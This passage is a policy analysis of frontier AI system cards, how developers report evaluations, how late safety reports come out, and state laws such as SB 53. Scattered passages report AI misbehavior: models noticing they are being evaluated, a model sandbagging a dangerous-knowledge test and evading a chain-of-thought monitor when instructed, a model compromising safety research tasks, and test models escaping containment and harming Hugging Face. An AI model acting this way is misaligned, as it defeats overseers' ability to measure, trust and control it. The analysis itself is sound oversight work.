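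Developers also test versions of a model that are earlier than the one they release. Anthropic begins its findings on biology and AI research by saying that it ran all the section's evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it says that several biology scores came from an earlier version without the usual safety training. Using such a version makes sense because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. But the first statement is at best loosely worded, and a reader can find the inconsistency by comparing the two pages. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, likewise had access to a "near-final" version of Astra for three days.

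Some results never reach the public card, and others are easy to miss. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of research is whether AI has doubled the pace of its own progress. Anthropic says it has seen no sustained doubling, but it redacts many of the indicators it uses to judge this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found bad news "beneath a reassuring headline" in the card for those earlier models. AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the model had also become worse at handling self-harm risks. Simula saw the same pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. In the opening summary of the Fable 5.1 card, however, Anthropic reported a similar decline, in the handling of harmful requests.

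The hardest failure to fix is that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the basis for the company's overall view of alignment risk, lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

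A model could also hide its abilities. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. There is no sign that Astra underperformed on purpose without being told to.

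This makes some decisions safer to rely on than others. OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity doesn't depend on Astra's honesty, because a model can't fake a working exploit that experts have checked. Anthropic's Tier 1 decision and OpenAI's conclusion that Astra falls short of Critical in biology are findings that a model is below a threshold, so they depend on the model having performed as well as it could in testing.

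### How the cards compare in length and content

Long cards are now normal at the largest American developers. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 cards totaling about 476,000 words and tried to fit the most useful parts of each onto a trading card. Anthropic's were the longest on average. The resulting collection, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, lists Astra's card at 28,000 words, the longest of OpenAI's in the set.

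A reader who wants to check a threshold decision can skip most of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and most of OpenAI's card. Anthropic's has more than 200 pages, of which 45 cover the framework's risk evaluations and cybersecurity, 49 cover alignment, 40 cover ordinary capabilities such as coding and office work, and 27 cover the model's own welfare. OpenAI's has no section on welfare but has much more than Anthropic's on whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

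The collection has 28 entries, including nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Meta and two from Google DeepMind. xAI has one, for Grok 4.6 in August 2026, which Campsie and colleagues describe as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek also have one each, for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. These counts partly depend on which models the collectors chose, so they are a poor measure of how open each company is.

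The contents of system cards vary even more than their lengths. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards consist mostly of capability benchmarks, while others give much more room to safety tests and release decisions. Some report dozens of measured results and others only a handful. A short card with a clear threshold, the test conditions and a reasoned decision would be more useful to a checker than a long one without them. Readers are also less likely to find the paragraph that matters in a long card.

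### Standards for reporting tests

Several of these failures would be easy to fix if developers agreed on what to report. The best-developed proposal is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks and includes a three-page template. A developer using it would explain how each test relates to a real threat, how it built and scored the test, which model version it tested and with what tools, how the model and human experts performed, and how the results led to its conclusion.

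OpenAI's biology section already supplies much of this. For one test of laboratory protocols, it gives the number of questions (108), the number of scientists who set the human baseline (19), the pass mark (54%) and Astra's score with and without refusals (45.37% and 41.36%). But it leaves out the rule for combining test results. Astra passed three of four tests for the High threshold, two of which may now be too easy to be informative, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would have made the same decision after two passes. STREAM would push developers to explain how they combine results, which is what a checker most needs to know.

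Cybersecurity needs something similar. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported ExploitBench with the same number of attempts, scoring rule and limits on time and text, readers could have compared Mythos 5.1 with Astra directly. A common format would also make it obvious when a developer had left out the model version or the state of the safeguards. A standard can specify how developers describe a test while leaving them free to change which tests they run. That flexibility matters because fixed formats can go out of date quickly, as developers may point out, and both companies retired tests in these cards.

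No template can show that the numbers in it are correct. OpenAI could have filled in every line for its first, misconfigured run of HealthBench, and the scores would still have been wrong.

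## How late safety reports are measured and judged

Even a correct safety report is of limited use if it comes out after people have started relying on the model. Publication lag is the number of days from when a model becomes available to when its safety report is published. People who agree on every date in a release can still calculate different lags, because they differ on what counts as making a model available or publishing a report.

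### Choosing the dates

Developers usually make a model available in stages, first to their own staff, then perhaps to a few partners, then to anyone willing to try a version labeled "experimental" or "preview", and finally to all customers, which companies call general availability. A report's delay could be measured from any of these stages. For most purposes it should be measured from when people outside the company can use the model for their own work, because that is when they start to depend on it. A release to a handful of partners is a harder case, because the developer can brief the partners privately but can't brief everyone whom their use of the model might harm.

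Reports also come in stages. Google DeepMind, for example, publishes the full results of its dangerous-capability evaluations in safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards. The lag can be measured to the first card, when the public gets any documentation, or to the complete report, when outsiders get enough detail to question the decision to release.

The publication dates of safety reports can be hard to find. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives its publication date only as February 2026. Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives 19 February, but it has a single column for the "published or updated date", so an update can replace the original date. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list gives 27 June 2025, 94 days after the model came out, although Google published the first card in April. Critics could prove the April date because the Internet Archive had saved copies of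 the card.

Anthropic makes changes easier to track by putting a changelog at the front of its cards. One day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from another model and corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. Small corrections like these shouldn't change the date used to judge whether a report was late. But if a developer adds a whole category of missing test results, the public got those results on the day they were added, even if the card's cover has an earlier date.

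### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It labelled the model "Experimental" and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no report a week later. Google had also not answered their questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

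The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) and eight according to TIME. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager" and noted that it lacked important results, such as whether the model could be tricked into giving bioweapon instructions.

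On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google expanded the card to 17 pages. The new version described specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers for the first time, without naming them. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' safety reports, counted eight pages on frontier risks and half a page on external evaluations. Google published a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, says in its timeline *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that none of the technical reports up to June named the testers or disclosed whether governments had taken part.

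How late Google was depends on the choice of clock:

| Clock starts | Lag to the first card (16 April) | Lag to the detailed card (28 April) |
|---|---|---|
| When Google's staff first used the model (date unknown) | More than 22 days | More than 34 days |
| When the public first had access (25 March) | 22 days | 34 days |
| At general availability (after April) | None; the card came early | None; the card came early |

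Google preferred something close to the last of these starting points. In its April *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. The card's title also referred to the "Preview" version, not the "Experimental" one from March, so a reader who counted from the Preview's release would find a shorter delay or none. But in a footnote to a later version of the card, Google explained that the model it had been calling the Preview was "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The April card therefore described the model that the public had been using since March, so 22 days is the fairest figure for the first card's delay.

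Whether Google broke a promise by taking 22 days is less clear. It had pledged at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety information, but none of these pledges set a deadline. Most people will assume that a report promised for each release will come out at about the same time as the release, but in April 2025 a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

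The complaint about outside testers is stronger. In Seoul, Google had agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models' risks. PauseAI argues that Google explicitly violated this commitment, because it didn't disclose whether governments were involved even when reporters asked. That seems right for the spring of 2025. Google had mentioned "third-party external testers" but hardly explained how they were involved.

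On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians made both complaints in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. Three more have since signed. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever its label. They wanted Google to define deployment as public access, set a timeline for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. The letter's claim that the first card came "a month later" is a slight exaggeration.

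Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's statement that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through safety testing during development by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other outside testers. Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the model's release on 25 March, though most readers would take the company's statement to mean that AISI had tested it before release. The other testers Google named were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

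The public learned the testers' names from a magazine article 157 days after the release. AISI's work also came too late to influence the decision to release. This may not break the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, since companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and Google says it ran its own tests in advance. But the lawmakers were right to ask for the dates of outside tests as well as the testers' names, because without the dates readers can't tell whether a test was done early enough to stop a release.

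### Other late and missing reports

Google was not unusual in reporting late. OpenAI released Deep Research, a research tool, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. Like Google, OpenAI said it had tested the product rigorously before release. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

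That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a system card for it. A spokesperson justified this by saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to Techstrong.ai's *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose evaluation had found some risks below the level that would have blocked its release. Without a new report, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

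OpenAI could reasonably defend its handling of GPT-4.1 under its White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. The case is therefore better evidence that the pledge had a gap than that OpenAI broke it.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and TIME reported on 29 August that the company had yet to publish any safety report for it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, covers a faster model with abilities close to Grok 4's. A card like that gives a reader some idea of how the larger model might behave, but the company trained and tested them as separate products.

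Average lags are misleading when some reports are never published, as with GPT-4.1. The average leaves out missing reports, so a company can look faster by skipping its most awkward ones. A better measure is the share of a developer's releases that had a report on the first day, along with the share that had one a month later.

Short reports cause a similar problem. Critics faulted Meta's Llama 4 card for being about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer could reduce its lag to zero by publishing two pages on release day and adding the important results months later.

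### The main releases of 2026

Developers' own documents and some press reports give the release date and the safety report date for several important releases of 2026. The delays in this table run from when the first customers or partners outside the company got access to when the first system card or model card came out.

| Model | First outside users | Access | Card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
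| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 7 April | 7 April | 0 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Public | 19 May (inferred) | 19 May | 0 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Public (Fable), vetted users (Mythos) | 1 September | 1 September | 0 days |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Public | 2 September (inferred) | 2 September | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Public, with some cyber functions restricted | 3 September | 3 September | 0 days |
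| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected cybersecurity partners | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |

The two inferred dates come from a count in Shao (2026), *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. The cards for the first and last of these, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash, are dated 106 days apart. The simplest explanation is that Google published each card on release day, although two equal delays would produce the same gap.

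This is a clear improvement on the spring of 2025. State laws may be part of the reason, since they now require the largest developers to publish at or before deployment. But Google had already begun to change by November 2025, when it published both a card and a separate frontier safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. The longer report on Gemini 2.5 had not come out until June.

The only delay in the table depends on when counting starts. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported on 30 September that Google was giving Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The card and a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, are both dated 13 October. Counting only from when anyone can use the model would leave out some or all of the 13 days between these dates.

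The delay was much less serious than the one in 2025 because far fewer people had access, but it was probably avoidable. Anthropic also limited Mythos Preview to selected partners and never intended to release it to the public, yet it published a 244-page card the day those partners got access, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. If lateness were measured from general release, Anthropic could have skipped the card entirely without being late.

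Some other 2026 cards have clear dates, but there is no independent record of when customers got access to the models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, its Claude Sonnet 5 card 30 June, and its Claude Opus 5 card 24 July. Anthropic calls the tests in the Sonnet and Opus cards "pre-deployment evaluations", but the term refers only to when it ran the tests, not to when it published the results. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists most of the recent cards without dates, so a reader has to open each one to calculate the lag.

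A card published on the same day as its model can still contain old information. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the model's limitations, and the company had last updated that card five months earlier. If the two models' limitations differ, the public still lacks that part of the report, even though the measured lag is zero.

Variants of a model are a harder case. When Google said in 2025 that it would publish its fuller reports "once per model family", Bankston worried that versions tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity might get no evaluation results of their own. Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*), and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for later that month list a separate "Gemini 4 Neon for cyber". Officials would particularly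 want to know about a cybersecurity version. OpenAI often publishes an addendum to an existing card for a variant, as it did for GPT-6.1 Terra. This seems a sensible compromise, since the developer repeats only the tests that the changes might affect, and readers can see which version the results describe.

### Testing the reasons for delay

A safety report is most useful to people who still have a decision to make. For example, a hospital may be deciding whether to let its staff use a model, or a government agency may be deciding whether to warn banks about a new kind of attack. If the report comes three weeks late, the hospital may have already built the model into its routines, and attackers have had that time to experiment. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later.

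Google said it delayed the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 because the model was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, improves them using feedback, and publishes a card at the production launch. Calling a model experimental does not reduce the number of people who might misuse it or come to depend on it. Doshi's argument would be fair for a trial with a few hundred people, but by then Google had already offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME.

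A model may also never leave the experimental stage. Google DeepMind's list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, the company released "as an experimental model only". Under Doshi's rule, a developer would never have to publish a report on a model that stayed experimental.

OpenAI said it published nothing on GPT-4.1 because the model wasn't at the frontier. This reason has some merit, since a weaker model is unlikely to create a wholly new danger if a stronger one has already been fully tested. But a model can be weaker overall and still behave worse. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, and that its alignment risk was very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Users of the older Sonnet models could not have guessed this just from knowing that Sonnet 5 was behind the frontier. A shorter report is reasonable for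 such a model, but it should at least include the comparison showing that the model is behind the frontier.

Critics cite the speed of releases to explain late reports more than the companies do. Wachter blames growing pressure to be first. But Google published a separate card for each of its last three Flash models, even though the cards are dated only 23 and 20 days apart. This is evidence against treating speed as an excuse, although speed may have made the cards thinner.

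Outside testing is harder to fit into a fast release schedule. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside testers had with several of OpenAI's models. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. It spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio spent eight days on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The periods got shorter, but this doesn't prove a trend because the testers and their work differed. The cases do show that outsiders can produce useful results before release if they get access early enough.

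If every report had to be complete on release day, staff might rush their tests, or drop a slow but informative one because it would miss the deadline. A month's grace would avoid this, but it would leave users without evidence when they most need it. It would be better to require the results behind the release decision on release day, since the developer must already have them. The rest could follow later, provided that the developer lists what is still to come.

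Outside testers could follow the same schedule if developers named them, confirming the basic facts and that they weren't alarmed on release day, even if their detailed findings took longer. After Google published its Gemini 3 card, a commentator on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter asked why Google still didn't name its outside testers. By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had separate sections on independent external testing in general and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

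A late report doesn't prove that the developer tested late. Bankston suggested in April 2025 that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have finished them and chosen to hold back the results. The first possibility is much worse, because it means the company decided to release the model without the evidence. Google said it had tested beforehand. Developers could show when they tested by dating each test in the report.

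### When release day is too late

The table gives GPT-6 Astra a lag of zero, measured from public access. But OpenAI's staff were using the model by 7 August 2026 at the latest, when the company announced that it might be Critical in cybersecurity, and the system card came out 27 days after that. Measured from internal use, OpenAI was at least as slow as Google had been with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the announcement, since most internal models get no such notice, and for publishing more test results two days before the release. Outsiders knew that something dangerous might exist, although they didn't yet have the detailed evidence.

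A model can harm outsiders without ever going on sale. Someone could steal it, or it could act without authorization on the company's own computers and on other people's. OpenAI's test agents, for example, harmed Hugging Face, which did not need to be a customer to be affected. OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of its models because of this risk. In its account of Astra's safeguards, it describes the monitoring it added to the public version as a parallel to its "internal setup". The company can therefore collect evidence about how a model behaves in real work well before any customer sees a system card.

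However, it would be difficult to time every report from a model's first internal use. Training produces several versions, and developers often begin using one while they are still improving it, so a full report on an early version could be wrong about the final one. For example, the first version of GPT-5 that METR had access to was four weeks older than the released version, and a model can change a great deal in four weeks of training.

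For models used inside a company, regular reports, such as the 90-day updates that Charnock and colleagues propose, work better than reports tied to a launch. The measure of lateness would then be the age of the latest public evidence about the models the company is using. But without a strict rule about which changes require an earlier update, a company could use a powerful new model internally for nearly three months before the public heard of it.

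Outsiders cannot currently calculate that delay unless the developer reveals when internal use began. Developers could include in each system card the date when staff first used the model for real work. This would take almost no effort and would reveal little to competitors after the model's release.

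## Laws that make developers publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53 sets a deadline for each safety report and lets the state's attorney general seek a fine if a company breaks the law. The White House and Seoul pledges included no reporting deadlines or fines. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat much of its wording, and both take effect on 1 January 2027.

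### What California requires

The law, archived as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), sorts developers by computing power and revenue. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the computing total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

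A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with," and publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the company uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The remaining subjects are outside standards, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

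The framework has to cover only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a threshold for severe harm that is many times higher, so a company could follow it and still neglect risks that California's law requires it to address.

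The definition also covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, it would exclude a billion-dollar hack by a criminal who used a model but directed every step. Anthropic and OpenAI build many of their cyber safeguards to stop people who use models this way.

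### When the report is due

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put all this in a system card. The law sets no minimum for detail, so a developer could comply with a card much less detailed than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

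SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It makes no exception for models labeled "experimental" or "preview". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later. If it released a frontier model that way today, it would be in breach from the first day unless it had published the required information elsewhere.

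Gemini 4 Argon is harder to judge because there is an exception for giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google's cybersecurity partners got access to the model 13 days before its card came out. Google owed a report at that point if the partners were mostly using the model to find flaws in their own software, but not yet if they were mostly evaluating it. Internal use does not count as deployment, so OpenAI owed no transparency report while only its own staff were using Astra.

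SB 53 also removes the excuse that OpenAI gave for publishing nothing on GPT-4.1. A developer must publish a report on any model above the computing threshold, even if the company or a rival already has a more capable model. The weakness of this test is that developers don't have to report on a very capable model trained with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

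### Redactions, false statements and fines

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. No official approves the redactions in advance, but the company must keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the attorney general later brings a case.

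SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their framework. The ban extends beyond formal reports, so a statement in a press interview or blog post could violate it. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

A large developer risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. They don't apply to smaller frontier developers, although those developers must also publish basic reports and tell the truth.

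A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could have to pay it. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, and a court that counted every day or every model separately could arrive at a much larger sum. But the attorney general can't use the law to block a release. A company that thought a launch was worth more than the likely fine could go ahead, although it would have to defend its conduct in court and in public.

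### The company writes the rules

California decides which subjects a framework must cover and when each report is due, but leaves nearly all the safety rules to the company. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

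For example, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to treat a model that can break into hardened systems as a special case, or to pause work on one. OpenAI chose the Critical threshold, the tests for it and the safeguards that a Critical model needs. If it had made these promises in the framework it published under SB 53 and then released Astra without the safeguards, the attorney general could have sued it for breaking its own rule, even though no California official had decided that the rule was necessary. That suit would have had no basis if OpenAI had never set the threshold.

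In 2024, when the pledges were voluntary, a company that ignored its framework could expect bad press and perhaps some resignations. Now the attorney general can take it to court and needs to show only that the company promised something and didn't do it. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the company's tests were scientifically inadequate.

According to the committee, lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed risk assessments of internal models from the public documents, and companies now send summaries to a state agency in confidence. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed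 it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further.

A large developer writes its own framework and can change it without anyone's approval. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the justification doesn't have to meet any standard. A company that expected its next model to cross a threshold could raise the threshold, release the model a week later, and disclose the change after that. The attorney general might still argue that the company had misled people in the meantime, but a breach of the framework itself would be hard to prove.

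It is also unclear which documents count as frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written one framework to meet legal requirements and keep another that is older and partly voluntary. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and both kinds of document seem to fit. A company would probably argue that it is bound only by the one it published to meet legal requirements. If a court agreed, promises that appear only in the older document could not be enforced under the duty to comply, though the ban on misleading statements would still cover them.

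### Does the law reward vague promises?

Developers that make precise promises already risk criticism for breaking them, and SB 53 adds the risk of a fine. One developer might promise not to release any model scoring above 50% on a named hacking test until two outside firms have each spent 100 hours attacking its safeguards, while a competitor promises to "take appropriate steps" if its tests raise concerns. If both then release dangerous models after a rushed week of testing, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A sensible lawyer would therefore have advised the first developer to use vaguer wording like its competitor's.

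Existing frameworks leave this kind of room for interpretation, including through OpenAI's "holistic judgment" and Anthropic's cyber tiers. To show that Anthropic broke its framework by putting Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the attorney general would have to prove that the model had "novel offensive capability", and experts could reasonably disagree about what that phrase covers.

Defenders of the law reply that a framework can't be empty, because a large developer that leaves out any of the ten required subjects violates the law. But this minimum is low. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to outside testing, and "we use outside testers when we consider it useful" arguably meets that requirement.

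The ban on false statements is a better answer to the problem of vague frameworks. A company with a vague framework has few commitments to break, but it still has to describe its tests and their results each time it releases a model. If it calls a single afternoon of testing "extensive", it may be liable even if its framework is vague. To avoid that liability, it would have to be vague in every system card as well, and customers and journalists would probably notice.

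The 30-day rule similarly helps when a company has already published a specific framework. If the company replaced a numerical threshold with a reference to judgment, it would have to announce and justify the change. The rule doesn't discourage a company from making its first framework vague.

Defenders can also point out that precise rules written by the state could become outdated. If a legislature had written into law the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI have since retired, companies would now have to run tests that no longer provide much information.

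I think the objection is right about the incentive but proves less than it seems to. SB 53 makes it risky for developers to lie about safety or ignore specific promises, and it does so without requiring much expertise from the state. But it does little to make them promise more. The law can do more when a company has already committed to more, so it works best on the developers that were already the most careful.

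### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut both maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also adopted California's revenue threshold.

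New York's amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs from California's law in two ways that affect how vague a framework can be. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office could explain what counts as enough detail, and it may consider requiring companies to publish more. California gave no agency a similar power over frameworks. If New York's office uses its power to write rules, that could matter more than the larger fines.

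Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps California's softer wording on frameworks but adds a yearly independent audit. Large developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare many system cards at once.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
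| Transparency report | At or before deployment | At or before deployment | At or before deployment |
| Changed framework | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
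| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |

To register, a company files a statement listing its owners, offices and contacts, and pays a share of the cost of administering the law. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. These provisions give the state no grounds to refuse a company because it objects to the company's safety practices. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

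Private citizens cannot sue for these fines in any of the three states. New York and Illinois explicitly rule out private lawsuits over violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty.

### When the Illinois duties begin

Published accounts give different effective dates for the Illinois law. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives 2027 for the law as a whole and 2028 for "certain obligations", including the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists registration and whistleblower protection under 2027 and the framework and audit under 2028, but its summary doesn't list the transparency report under either year.

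The text of the act settles most of the disagreement about when it takes effect. Its last section puts the whole law into effect on 1 January 2027, except for duties whose own clauses give a later date. The duty to write, publish and follow a framework and the audit requirement both begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The clauses on transparency reports, false statements, incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risk have no later date, so they apply from 2027. The Daily Herald was therefore wrong about the law as a whole, and both law firms were correct but incomplete.

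During 2027, Illinois will require a large developer to summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, but won't yet require it to have a framework. In practice, the developer will already have one to comply with California law.

It is less clear whether Illinois could fine a company in 2027 for breaking that framework. The penalties the Illinois General Assembly enacted cover a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and this clause has no delayed start date. But the duty to comply comes from the clause that takes effect in 2028, so a company would have a good argument that it can't be punished for a breach before then.

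The delay will probably matter more for the audit than for the framework. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together are in effect a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. A company that wants to publish a single framework for all three will have to meet New York's standard of detail by January 2027.

### OpenAI's call for a stricter SB 53

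On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed a year earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while training or evaluating them. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

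The request followed the break-in at Hugging Face that July, when two models in internal testing escaped their test environment and reached the open internet. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these events triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, partly because the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI disclosed its own incident voluntarily. Earlier drafts of the law were broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm as one of the concessions to the bill's opponents.

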